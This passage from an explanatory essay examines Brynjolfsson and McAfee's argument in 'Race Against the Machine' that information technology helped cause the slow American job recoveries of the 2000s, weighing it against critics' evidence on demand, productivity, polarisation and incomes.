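# Race Against the Machine and the argument that information technology is eroding middle-skill employment

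## The American jobs slump of 2000–2011 and the explanations on offer

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), self-published the short e-book *Race Against the Machine* in October 2011, when 8.8% of the American labour force was out of work. They argued that digital technology was advancing faster than workers and institutions could adapt, and that this helped to explain why jobs had not come back after the recession of 2007–2009. Few economists at the time thought computers were much to blame.

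Brynjolfsson, who directed MIT's Center for Digital Business, and McAfee, its associate director, had previously studied mostly the benefits of computing. According to *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment*, a notice in MIT Sloan Management Review from the week of the book's release, they first planned a cheerful book called "The Digital Frontier" but changed course after two years without much improvement in hiring. The final subtitle includes the phrase "irreversibly transforming employment". A longer sequel, *The Second Machine Age*, followed.

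### Two recoveries that were slow to bring jobs

The slump had two parts, a mild recession from March to November 2001 and a severe one from December 2007 to June 2009. Those dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body of economists whose dating of American recessions is treated as official. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the bureau's committee goes mostly by output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces. A recession can therefore end officially while employers are still cutting jobs. A **jobless recovery** is a period after a recession in which output grows again but employment grows very slowly or not at all.

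The years after 2001 fit that description closely. Cashell (2003), in *Employment Growth in the Current Economic Expansion*, noted that output had passed its previous peak by the end of 2001, but employment was still below its peak in July 2003. Labonte and Levine (2004), also at the Congressional Research Service, found in *The “Jobless Recovery” From the 2001 Recession* that private employers kept cutting jobs for 21 months after the recession ended, 1.3 million in all. Employment normally starts to grow within three months. Labonte and Levine traced the phrase "jobless recovery" to the early 1990s, when unemployment kept rising for 16 months after a recession ended. Two such recoveries in a row made people wonder whether this was a trend. The recovery from the 2001 recession did eventually bring jobs, and unemployment fell from a peak of 6.3% in June 2003 to 4.4% by May 2007.

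The unemployment rate then more than doubled. In the monthly series now published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures employment, the rate was 9.5% when the recession ended in June 2009 and reached 10.0% that October, 5.6 percentage points above its May 2007 level. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) gave the rise as more than 5.7 points in *Race Against The Machine*, a research brief with the same title as the book, probably because they used figures that the agency later revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) still listed the October 2009 rate as 10.1%. The difference does not affect Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument.

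Payrolls, the count of jobs that employers report, allow a direct comparison of the two episodes. The job losses below come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Nonfarm payroll employment has risen by 4.6 million since its recent low* and *Payroll employment highest since January 2008* (2014), and the recovery times come from Brookings' *Slow but Steady* (2014).

| | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
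|---|---|---|
| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% (June 2003) | 10.0% (October 2009) |
| Payroll jobs lost, from peak to low point | 2.7 million | 8.7 million |
| Months that payrolls kept falling after the recession ended | 21 | 8 |
| Time until payrolls regained their old peak | 4 years | 6 years 4 months |

By one measure the later recovery was less jobless than the earlier one, since payrolls began to grow after eight months instead of 21. But the job losses had been three times as deep, and employers were very slow to reverse them. In November 2011, 47 months after the recession began, employment was still more than 4% below its starting level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession Of 2007–2009* (2012). At the same point after the start of the 1973 recession, it had been more than 7% higher than when that recession began.

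The problem was weak hiring, as layoffs had soon returned to normal. Unfilled jobs fell from 4.8 million in March 2007 to 2.1 million in July 2009, the lowest number since the count began, and were only slightly above three million in the autumn of 2011. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were struck that businesses had started buying machines again without adding workers. By 2010, spending on equipment and software had recovered to 95% of its peak.

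### Counting jobs and counting output

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. People who give up looking are no longer counted, which lowers the unemployment rate. Economists therefore also watch the **employment-to-population ratio**, the share of the adult population, or of a stated age group, that has a job. In the figures Labonte and Levine used, it fell from 64.3% in March 2001 to 62.2% in August 2003, slightly more than the unemployment rate rose over the same months.

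**Labour productivity** is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff make 400 loaves in 40 hours, their productivity is ten loaves an hour. Give them a better oven, so that they make 400 loaves in 32 hours, and it rises to 12.5. The owner can now cut eight hours of work, or keep the hours and try to sell more bread. For a whole economy the arithmetic is roughly:

growth in hours worked = growth in output − growth in productivity

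If productivity grows by 3% a year and output by only 2%, hours of work must shrink by about 1%. The debate is over whether slow output growth or fast productivity growth explains the missing jobs. Labonte and Levine blamed slow output growth. Output grew at 2.6% in the first seven quarters after the 2001 recession, when more than 5% is typical, and they called weak spending the most compelling explanation. To the claim that productivity was killing jobs, they answered that higher productivity does not depress demand as long as the workers or investors who receive the extra income quickly spend it.

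Productivity figures from around a recession also need care, because employers often cut hours faster than output falls, which raises output per hour without any new technology. By the Bureau's count, this happened in eight of the eleven recessions up to 2009, including the latest.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee later used the term **great decoupling** for the gap that opened around 2000 between rising US productivity and flat employment. Whether technology caused the gap is a separate question.

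### Too little spending, or the wrong skills

**Cyclical unemployment** comes from too little spending in the economy and ends when spending recovers. For example, a restaurant lays off a waiter when fewer people eat out and rehires him when customers return. **Structural unemployment** persists after spending recovers, because workers' skills or locations do not match the jobs on offer. A machinist in Michigan whose factory has closed cannot readily fill a nursing job in Texas, even if spending on health care rises.

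The distinction between cyclical and structural unemployment matters because the remedies differ. A government can respond to cyclical unemployment with stimulus, such as tax cuts, payments to households and states, or road building. When unemployment is structural, extra spending mostly adds to the public debt, and the money would do more good if it went to retraining people or helping them move.

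The Congressional Budget Office compared the two kinds of remedy in *Understanding and Responding to Persistently High Unemployment* (2012). It judged weak demand to be the primary cause of the high unemployment. It thought policies to raise demand could reduce unemployment substantially in 2012 and 2013, although the borrowing would eventually lower incomes unless Congress later offset it. It expected little from training over those two years, mainly because the programmes could not expand enough in that time.

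The same analysts expected some cyclical unemployment to become structural. By the end of 2009 more than 40% of the unemployed had been looking for work for over six months, compared with about a quarter in the recession of the early 1980s. People who go that long without a job lose skills, and some employers assume that they are poor workers. The unemployment rate of 2011 was not enough to tell whether the cause was a shortage of spending or a mismatch of skills, because both leave people out of work. The clearest test is what happens to unemployment once spending has recovered.

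### An old fear

Brynjolfsson and McAfee worry about a particular kind of structural unemployment. **Technological unemployment** arises when machines replace workers faster than people find new work for them. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in 1930, calling it a "new disease" caused by labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour".

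Miller and Atkinson (2013), in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, collected later episodes of alarm about machines taking jobs. They worked at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more automation, and wrote partly to refute Brynjolfsson and McAfee. They therefore chose the episodes to serve an argument, but the episodes did happen. During the Depression, a local union leader urged President Roosevelt to take the loading machines out of the coal mines and the tractors off the farms. Congress held hearings on automation in 1955. In 1961, with unemployment at 6.7%, President Kennedy set up an Office of Automation and Manpower in the Department of Labor. In 1966, a federal commission reported that technology did not threaten employment, but called for stronger social protection for workers.

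By then the unemployment rate had fallen to 3.8%. Miller and Atkinson wrongly describe this as a record low. The rate averaged 2.9% in 1953, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). Still, unemployment had fallen a long way, and officials had become less alarmed as it fell.

Something similar happened to Jeremy Rifkin, whose 1995 book *The End of Work* predicted that machines would push millions onto the unemployment rolls. Five years after it came out the rate averaged 4.0%. Brynjolfsson and McAfee knew this history and conceded that low unemployment from the 1980s to 2007 had done much to discredit such fears. (That is generous to the 1980s. The rate touched 10.8% in late 1982.)

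Miller and Atkinson conclude that people blame machines whenever jobs are scarce for some other reason, and stop when the jobs return. This seems about right for officials and commentators, but less so for workers, whom Gallup's polls in the 1970s and 1980s found consistently worried about automation. Past false alarms are a reason to doubt the next one, but they do not prove it false. Total employment can also recover while particular kinds of workers suffer heavy and permanent losses.

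### Whose jobs

Economists who study those losses usually start from tasks. A **routine task** follows rules explicit enough for a programmer to write as a program, and it can be manual or mental. Working out a weekly payroll is routine because it involves multiplying hours by the wage and subtracting tax. Fitting the same door to the same car body all day is also routine. Clearing tables in a crowded café takes little schooling, but it is not routine, because no two tables look alike and customers keep getting in the way. Calming an angry client is not routine either.

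Many routine tasks belong to **middle-skill jobs**, those near the middle of the pay or education range, such as clerk, machine operator or salesperson. Some studies rank occupations by average pay and others by schooling, so two studies can disagree about the "middle" simply because they include different people in it.

**Job polarisation** occurs when high-paid and low-paid occupations gain shares of employment while middle-paid occupations lose share. A town with 100 workers might have 30 managers and engineers, 40 clerks and machine operators, and 30 cleaners and carers. If those numbers are 36, 28 and 36 ten years later, the town's jobs have polarised sharply, but it still has 100 of them. Even undisputed polarisation therefore does not by itself explain a slump.

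Polarisation differs from an older idea, **skill-biased technological change**, which is technical progress that raises the demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. In the simplest version of that idea, demand rises steadily with skill, so cleaners should do worse than clerks, whereas clerks do worst when jobs polarise. Brynjolfsson and McAfee draw on both ideas, and the difference affects what workers should be advised to train for.

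### Where the parties differ

Much of the disagreement over *Race Against the Machine* comes from people answering different questions, and an economist can agree with Brynjolfsson and McAfee on one and disagree with them on another.

Did computers remove middle-skill jobs, or did something else, such as competition from Chinese factories? If computers were the cause, did the loss of those jobs also make recoveries jobless, or did the mix of work change while weak spending held down total employment?

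Brynjolfsson and McAfee believed that technology was speeding up and had left many people behind. Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen in *The Great Stagnation*, held that innovation had slowed down. Both sides cited the same stagnant incomes as evidence.

Miller and Atkinson say that labour-saving machines do not reduce total employment, because the savings go back into the economy as demand for other things, which people have to make.

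Finally, the explanations differed on whether the slump would last. The unemployment rate was 8.5% in December 2011. The weak-spending explanation implied that it would fall back to roughly its 2007 level once spending recovered. The word "irreversibly" in the book's subtitle, taken at face value, gave reason to doubt this.

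## The book's argument: technology outpacing workers and institutions

Brynjolfsson and McAfee began with three explanations for the missing jobs and found each incomplete. The business cycle explanation was that the economy was growing too slowly to put people back to work. The stagnation explanation was that America's ability to innovate had been in a long decline since before the recession. The "end of work" explanation, which they named after Rifkin's book, was that machines were making workers unnecessary.

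Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in their research brief that weak demand was real but "not the whole story". They agreed with the stagnation camp that median income had stopped growing robustly, but blamed fast innovation for this, not slow innovation. Like Rifkin, they believed computers were changing work deeply, but in the book's first chapter they denied that all human workers would become obsolete. They thought some skills had become more valuable than ever and others worthless.

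*Race Against the Machine* calls the situation the "Great Restructuring" and attributes the trouble to technology changing faster than schools, firms and laws. It argues that fast technological change would do little lasting harm if they kept pace.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not estimate how many of the missing jobs were due to technology and how many to weak demand, which makes their thesis hard to refute. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), a technologist who admired the book, called productivity growth from computing a main reason for the jobless recovery, but also wrote that companies would see no need to hire until consumers spent more. The two claims are compatible, because the faster productivity grows, the more spending it takes to keep everyone employed. However, the second claim is also consistent with weak demand being the only cause.

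### What computers had started to do

Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied mostly on examples to show that technology was speeding up, and set them against *The New Division of Labor*, a 2004 book by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Levy and Murnane had argued that computers could take over tasks with explicit rules, such as arithmetic, but not tasks in which people recognise patterns without being able to state the rules, such as turning a truck left across oncoming traffic. They also thought that complex communication, meaning conversation that is complicated, emotional or ambiguous, would be very hard for machines.

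In 2004, driving still seemed too hard for computers. That year the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles. (Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book gives the length of the course as 150 miles, but their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, gives 142.) Six years later Google announced that its modified Toyotas had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads without human involvement, and more than 140,000 with minor help from the person behind the wheel. In the book's second chapter, which appears in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that engineers had largely met the challenge of automating driving on populated roads.

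*Race Against the Machine* was premature in its judgment of Google's driverless cars, since the thousand miles of driving it cited is roughly what an American driver covers in a month. But the book was right about the direction of the technology. By 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in American cities.

The book's example for communication was GeoFluent, a translation service Lionbridge developed with IBM. One client company tried it on online chats between its English-speaking staff and customers writing in Chinese or Spanish. About 90% of the participants said the translations were clear enough to act on. The test was easier than translation in general, because the chats were all about the client's products and Lionbridge could improve the software with its earlier translations.

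In February 2011, IBM's supercomputer Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against the two most successful contestants in the show's history. The quiz's clues are full of puns, so Watson had to combine language with pattern recognition. For each clue, it generated between three and five hundred candidate answers, gathered evidence for each one and ranked them by score. It finished with more than three times as much money as its nearest rival. Doug Laney, commenting under the authors' article, pointed out that Watson received the clues as text and the signal to buzz electronically, while its opponents had to read, listen and press a button. This makes Watson's margin of victory less impressive, but not its ability to answer the clues.

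The example closest to ordinary employment was legal document review. Before an American trial each side has to hand over relevant documents, and firms used to employ large numbers of lawyers to read them. In January 2011 the company Blackstone Discovery used software to help analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. By one estimate, such software could let one lawyer do the work of 500. A former company lawyer used similar software to recheck old cases and found that his colleagues had been only 60% accurate.

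All of these examples date from 2010 or 2011, so none of them can have caused job losses in the recessions of 2001 or 2008. To explain those losses, Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed to older technology: the personal computer in the 1980s, then the World Wide Web and large business software packages in the 1990s. The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for the economics website Econlib, took them to mean that computers had been displacing people at a growing rate for more than a decade while the housing boom hid the damage. On that reading, the newer robots and quiz champions are a warning about what comes next.

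### The chessboard calculation

Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained the suddenness of these advances with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on the cheapest kind of chip had been doubling every 12 months. Engineers later settled on a longer period, most often 18 months. Software improved too. The computer scientist Martin Grötschel found that computers solved one standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

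Brynjolfsson and McAfee use a story from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil to show why people tend to underestimate repeated doubling. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The total after *n* squares is 2ⁿ − 1 grains. After 32 squares, half the board, the total is about 4 billion grains, the harvest of one large field, which the emperor can supply. After all 64, the heap is bigger than Mount Everest.

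They then asked which square business computing had reached. Government statisticians first listed information technology as a category of business investment in 1958, so they started there and used the 18-month period:

1958 + (32 doublings × 1.5 years) = 1958 + 48 = 2006

By this count, computers had just entered the second half of the board when the driverless car and Watson appeared. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admitted that nobody could date this entry precisely, and the date depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 1990 with Moore's original doubling time of 12 months, or 2022 with the two-year doubling time that some writers prefer.

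On every square of the chessboard, including the 33rd, the new pile is larger than all the earlier piles together by exactly one grain. A writer in 1988, after twenty doublings, could have said correctly that the next step would exceed all previous steps in computing combined. The story conveys well how large each step has become, but it can't be used to date a turning point.

The argument is weaker in linking computing power to useful work. *Technology Shall Lead Us*, a review in Law & Liberty, revisited the forecasts Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009. Chips had become as powerful as he expected, but people did not yet talk to their computers most of the time, and machine translation was not routine. The review warned that similar forecasts by Brynjolfsson and McAfee might take decades to come true, if they ever did. Speech recognition and translation have since become everyday tools, so "if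 ever" was too sceptical, but the warning about timing was fair.

Under the heading "Where People Still Win (at Least for Now)", Brynjolfsson and McAfee described the limits of machines. Robots were clumsy and fell down stairs, so gardeners and restaurant busboys seemed safe for the time being. Plumbers and nurses also had to solve problems constantly while doing physical work. Computers could not transfer what they had learned about chess to another game, write a great novel or come up with a good idea for a business.

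### Why a faster technology leaves institutions behind

Economists use the term **general-purpose technology** for an invention that changes most of the economy, such as steam power or electricity. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whom Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote, wrote that many industries use such a technology, that it keeps improving, and that it makes research and invention in those industries more productive. Computers have all three properties. By 2011, even farms and mines were spending billions of dollars a year on digital equipment.

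The third property causes the lag. A company gains little from a general-purpose technology until it changes how it works to suit the technology. An insurer that buys computers but keeps its paper forms, departments and old job descriptions will use them mainly as typewriters. To gain more, it has to redesign how a claim moves through the firm, which takes years, and train people for work that did not exist before.

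Steam and electricity required such changes too, and the economy adjusted. Millions of people left farming, and even more found work in factories and services, because entrepreneurs found new uses for labour and workers learned the skills. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that the adjustment might go worse this time because no earlier technology had improved continuously at anything like the pace of computers. Computers also directly affected the work of the 60% of the labour force who mainly handled information, and increasingly that of the other 40%. Kling thought this breadth explained why jobs had disappeared in so many industries at once, which sceptics had cited as evidence that restructuring did not cause the slump. On this view, jobs disappeared across industries because nearly all of them were using the same technology.

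### Three sets of winners and losers

Brynjolfsson and McAfee believed that computers made the country as a whole richer, but that no economic law guarantees everyone, or even most people, a share of the gain. Suppose total income rises from 100 to 110 while the income of the richest tenth of the population rises from 30 to 45. The income of the other nine-tenths then falls from 70 to 65, even though the economy has grown. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the losers could be a majority, and they described three divisions between winners and losers. Their charts of these divisions appear in slides from The Hamilton Project (2015), an economic policy programme in Washington.

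*Race Against the Machine* argues that technology favours high-skilled workers over others, which economists call skill-biased technological change. For example, a spreadsheet makes a financial analyst more productive and a bookkeeper less necessary. Lawrence Mishel, then president of the Economic Policy Institute, objected that Brynjolfsson and McAfee also relied on job polarisation, and that the two ideas could not both be true, since middle-wage workers cannot gain on low-wage workers and fall behind them at the same time. Each idea might fit a different period, but Mishel thought that neither fitted the 2000s, when digitisation should have had its greatest effect.

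Digital technology lets the best performers in a field, the superstars, serve a whole market. Good local singers could once make a living because famous singers could not be in every town at once. Recordings can be sold everywhere, and listeners will almost always choose a slightly better singer if both cost the same, so small differences in talent become large differences in income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also applied this argument to companies and their managers. When the drugstore chain CVS improves a procedure in software, it can install the improvement in about 4,000 stores at once, so a good decision by top managers is worth far more than it used to be.

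The evidence has supported the theory where economists could isolate its effects. Koenig, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, studied American entertainers in the 1940s and 1950s. Local television stations opened in some places before others, and they had to film live and nearby, so local performers who had played to one auditorium could now reach a city. Pay rose most for the top performers, while entertainers below star level lost out.

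Mishel accepted that top incomes had soared but did not believe that superstars explained the rise. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, he cited his research with Josh Bivens, which traced two-thirds of the increase to executives' pay and to the financial sector's growth and higher pay. Singers and athletes accounted for only a minor part. Top incomes had also moved closely with the stock market, especially in its last two crashes, as one would expect if the money came from share options and bankers' bonuses.

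The two-thirds figure alone does not refute Brynjolfsson and McAfee, because they counted chief executives and financiers among their superstars. They argued that technology had given such people larger markets and let them supervise many more employees. Mishel's best evidence that this does not explain their higher pay is that firms had grown for many decades before the 1980s without any surge in executive pay. Something else must have changed, and the way companies handed out shares is a likelier cause than software. Mishel's argument is stronger except in entertainment and a few similar markets.

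If a firm replaces employees with machines, income that used to go to wages goes to the machines' owners. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were more cautious on this point, writing only that technology had "probably" increased capital's share of income. Kling drew a bolder conclusion from their remark that profits were at a 50-year high as a share of the economy. He reasoned that idle factories reduce profits in an ordinary slump, so high profits alongside high unemployment suggested restructuring rather than weak demand. However, firms that cut staff faster than they lose sales can produce the same pattern without any new machines.

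Brynjolfsson and McAfee soon changed their view of the division between capital and labor. In a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* article, "New World Order," Brynjolfsson argued that automation would squeeze the owners of ordinary capital as well as ordinary workers, because machines that make machines increase the supply of capital and lower its price. The winners would be the people who came up with new ideas and products.

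### Why displaced workers might not find new work

Unequal gains do not by themselves reduce the number of jobs. Miller and Atkinson reply that the savings from machines return to the economy as new spending. This would hold even if the rich received all the savings, as long as they spent them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore needed to explain why the rich might not spend them.

In a passage that Kling quotes, *Race Against the Machine* suggests that skilled workers who earn more may save the extra money or take more time off, while less skilled workers lose their jobs, go on disability benefits or give up looking for work. In the book's words, "Both groups work less than before, so overall output falls."

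Suppose an accountant and a clerk together bill clients in other towns $140,000 a year. The accountant earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work, the clerk earns $40,000, and both spend everything in the local shops. Then free software takes over the clerk's work. If the accountant works the same hours, collects the whole $140,000 and spends it in the shops, the shops lose nothing, and anything the clerk produces in a new job is a gain for the town.

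Now suppose she works 1,800 hours to enjoy life a little. She bills $126,000, which is still $26,000 more than before, and saves $16,000 of it. The clerk finds no job at a wage he would accept and stops looking.

| | Before the software | After, if she works less and saves |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's income | $100,000 | $126,000 |
| Clerk's wages | $40,000 | $0 |
| Value of work done | $140,000 | $126,000 |
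| Spending in local shops | $140,000 | $110,000 |

The software works perfectly, yet output and spending have both fallen. The shops need fewer staff, and the workers they let go spend less in turn. Because the clerk has stopped looking for work, he does not count as unemployed, but the employment-to-population ratio falls, as does the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

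The example holds only if nobody borrows and spends the $16,000. Normally a bank would lend it to a firm that wanted to invest, and if too few firms wanted to borrow, the central bank would lower interest rates until more did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve had already held its main rate close to zero for almost three years and could not lower it much further, which makes the mechanism more believable for that year than for an ordinary one. The mechanism is also closer to the cyclical explanation than Brynjolfsson and McAfee's talk of restructuring suggests, because the damage comes from too little spending, and a tax cut or a road-building programme would relieve it for a time. But the shortage would return for as long as technology kept moving income towards people who save more of it.

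Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that these effects "may" happen but did not estimate their size. Kling liked the book but found it "a bit short on empirical evidence".

### Horses

*The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014) keeps the argument and divides technology's effects into "bounty", the growth in wealth and choice, and "spread", the growth in inequality. It also explains more plainly how a worker loses out. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for one dollar, that person must accept a dollar an hour or find another way to make a living.

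Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee also tell the story of a chief executive who had known for more than a decade that software had made many of his company's routine office jobs unnecessary. Cutting them while profits were rising was awkward, but the recession gave him a reason, and when demand returned he found he could expand without those employees. The story shows how a temporary fall in spending could turn into a permanent loss of jobs, though it is only one man's account. Their comparison of Kodak, which once had nearly 150,000 employees, with the photo-sharing service Instagram, which 15 people created, is more misleading because Instagram relied on telephones, networks and computers that many other people made and ran.

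*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, published by Brynjolfsson and McAfee in 2015, returns to a comparison between workers and horses that the economist Wassily Leontief made in 1983 and that they had already quoted in *Race Against the Machine*. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, despite the railway and the telegraph. After the car and the tractor arrived, it fell to three million by 1960. Someone in 1900 could have dismissed worries about the horse's future by pointing to sixty years of growth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider it no better to argue that unlimited human wants guarantee jobs, since people wanted ever more transport throughout the twentieth century and this did not help horses.

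Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless rejected Leontief's conclusion that people would be displaced as horses had been. People want some things only from other people, such as a coach's encouragement or the company in a favourite bar. People could still do much that machines could not, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought this unlikely to change within a decade. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. As a model for a "robot dividend", Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed to Alaska, which pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenue ($1,884 in 2014). People can also vote, or revolt if voting fails.

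Only the first two differences keep people in work. The others are ways to live without it, and they are less secure than the article suggests, because the poorest half of the population owns almost nothing and a dividend lasts only while those in power allow it. Brynjolfsson himself later warned in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that in a fully automated economy, people whose labour nobody needed would be in a weak bargaining position if those who controlled the technology decided to stop sharing.

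### Racing with machines

The remedies proposed in 2011 were much more optimistic. Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised workers to compete alongside machines rather than against them, using chess as an example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But they wrote in the book's fourth chapter that by 2011 the best player in the world was a team of people using computers, rather than a person or a computer alone.

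Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In *You can't run with the machines*, a response to the 2014 sequel, Haldar objected that advice to work with computers prepares people for tasks computers cannot do today but may be able to do by the time the training pays off. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had themselves just described how computers overcame Levy and Murnane's limits within six years.

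Brynjolfsson and McAfee's main proposal was organisational innovation, meaning new kinds of companies and ways of working that combine people with cheap technology. They saw the growing number of middle-skill workers without good jobs as an opportunity for entrepreneurs, who could hire them for businesses nobody had thought of yet. Websites already let people sell T-shirt designs, raise money from strangers or distribute an app to millions of phones. In principle, they wrote, tens of millions of people could each be the leading expert in some tiny field, and the economics of superstars would then reward many people instead of a few.

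This is the least convincing part of the book. Kling replied that when starting a business is easy, everyone does it and competition drives down profits, so most of the gain goes to the companies that run the platforms, such as Apple, Google and Amazon. The reviewer in Stanford Social Innovation Review pointed out that schools produce many generalists but hardly any of the "hyperspecialists" the plan requires.

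Education was the other half of the programme. The United States had fallen from first to tenth place in the share of citizens with college degrees, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought this was connected to schools' slow adoption of computers. They wanted to combine recorded or remote lessons with local teachers, test different methods and copy what worked. They would also separate teaching from examining, so that a certificate showed what someone had learned rather than which college had admitted them. They thought leadership, teamwork and creativity deserved more attention because machines were least likely to take them over.

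The book closes its advice with 19 steps for government. They include:

- paying teachers more
- investing in infrastructure
- removing barriers to starting a business
- separating health insurance from employment, so that people can change jobs or start a company without losing cover
- cutting the subsidies that the financial industry receives

Kling, who favours small government, expected his readers to strongly dislike the first two and applaud the rest. He found more good ideas than bad ones.

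Most of these steps would be sensible even if Brynjolfsson and McAfee were wrong about technology and jobs, but they fit the diagnosis less well. If joblessness lasts because the winners save their gains and the losers have nothing to spend, the direct cure is to move money from the winners to the losers, which better schools would take a generation to do. The robot dividend of 2015 is closer to such a transfer, but by then Brynjolfsson and McAfee had stopped assuming that there would always be enough work.

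## The evidence the book draws from the 2000s

Kling's complaint that *Race Against the Machine* was short on evidence is fair. To show that technology was eliminating jobs, Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on a few national statistics from the 2000s and a collection of business examples. The statistics moved as their argument predicted, at about the right time, but this is only a correlation in national totals, and many other things changed in the same years. A stronger test would compare firms, industries or towns that adopted computers quickly with similar ones that adopted them slowly.

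### A decade without new jobs

The American population grew by 30 million in the 2000s. Going by past experience, the economy needed about 18 million more jobs to keep up, but it added none. According to a review of the book in the New York Journal of Books, the employment-to-population ratio fell from 64% to 58% as a result. Lohr (2011) noted in the New York Times that no previous decade since the Depression had passed without job growth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee inferred that the old link between creating value and creating jobs had weakened or broken.

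The choice of dates makes the decade look worse. The decade began near the top of a boom and ended near the bottom of a severe recession, in which employers cut 8.7 million jobs. If net job growth over the decade was zero, employers must have added roughly as many jobs before the recession as they cut during it, whereas eight years of normal growth would have required about 14 million. By this rough count, a third of the 18 million missing jobs were missing before the recession, and the rest went missing during it.

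Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case rests mainly on the earlier third, which the financial crisis cannot explain. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in a November 2011 editorial, *When droids take your job*, that job growth was the slowest since the Depression even without the losses of 2008 and 2009.

MIT Technology Review's *"Tectonic Shifts" in Employment* (2011) added that output and productivity grew faster from 2000 to 2007 than in any decade since the 1960s. This is wrong about output, which grew 2.4% a year in that period and 3.3% a year in the 1990s, according to figures the economist Jared Bernstein quotes in *Before blaming the robots, let's get the policy right* (2014). The slow job growth is therefore less of a puzzle, because output was also growing slowly.

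### Investment, profits and household income

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought spending on equipment and software was evidence against a simple shortage of demand. By 2010 it had returned to 95% of its peak, which they called the fastest recovery of equipment investment in a generation. Lohr cites another of their figures, that such spending had risen by 26% since June 2009 while payrolls were flat.

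The 26% is measured from the end of the recession, when spending was very low, and spending had still reached only 95% of its peak. The category also includes trucks and drilling rigs. Bernstein made the more serious objection that business investment grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1990s, when jobs were plentiful. If companies were replacing people with machines at a faster rate, one would expect investment to have grown faster. He conceded that a dollar bought far more computing power over time, so spending may understate how much computers were doing.

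The 50-year high in profits is measured as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Lohr reported that analysts expected the large companies in the Standard & Poor's 500 index to earn a record $927 billion in 2011. Kling, at Econlib, had expected high profits to speed up the recovery, because companies with money to spare could hire people to develop the business. Their reluctance to hire was another reason he favoured restructuring over weak demand as an explanation.

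Foreign growth may be a simpler explanation for some of those companies. The New York Journal of Books reviewer observed that many American firms were adding jobs and sales faster abroad than at home, which could raise their profits without much hiring in the United States.

Later research gave the argument about profits better support than the book had. In *The Great Decoupling*, an interview with Bernstein and Raman (2015) for Harvard Business Review, McAfee described research by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labour's share of GDP fell in 42 of 59 countries. They concluded that information technology had made equipment cheaper, so companies spent more on equipment and less on workers. This does not show that employment fell, because a country can pay its workers a smaller share of its income without employing fewer of them.

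Median income was the figure that most directly concerned ordinary families. GDP per head is a mean, the total divided by the number of people, whereas median household income is the income of the middle household when all households are ranked by income. For example, five households that earn $20,000, $40,000, $50,000, $80,000 and $110,000 have a mean income of $60,000 and a median of $50,000. If ten years later they earn $18,000, $38,000, $49,000, $85,000 and $160,000, the mean has risen to $70,000 but the median has fallen to $49,000.

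According to the Los Angeles Times editorial, median income in the United States fell over the 2000s for the first time since records began in the 1950s. In December 2012, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, in The Christian Science Monitor, that the average household earned less than in 1997 after inflation. Kling cited a study of ten countries that found median income had grown more slowly than output in all of them. This makes purely American causes, such as tax cuts, less likely to be the whole explanation, but it does not separate the effects of technology from those of world trade, which also affected all ten countries.

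The dates are hard to explain by a single cause. Brynjolfsson told Bernstein and Raman that median income growth began to falter in the 1980s, which he and McAfee connected with the arrival of the personal computer. Employment did not fall behind until around 2000. Any account in which computers caused both must explain why they held down pay for almost twenty years, including the boom of the late 1990s, before they held down the number of jobs.

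### Sales workers per million dollars

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also looked at sales work, which often depends on conversation. They had described conversation as difficult for machines, yet retailers were automating quickly. Vending machines sold iPods and bathing suits, and touch-screen kiosks answered shoppers' questions. In the chapter that WBUR published, they reported that the number of US sales workers per $1 million of inflation-adjusted GDP fell nearly 14%, from 2.08 in 1995 to 1.79 in 2002.

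A reader could easily take this to mean that 14% of sales jobs had disappeared. But the number of jobs also depends on how much the economy produces:

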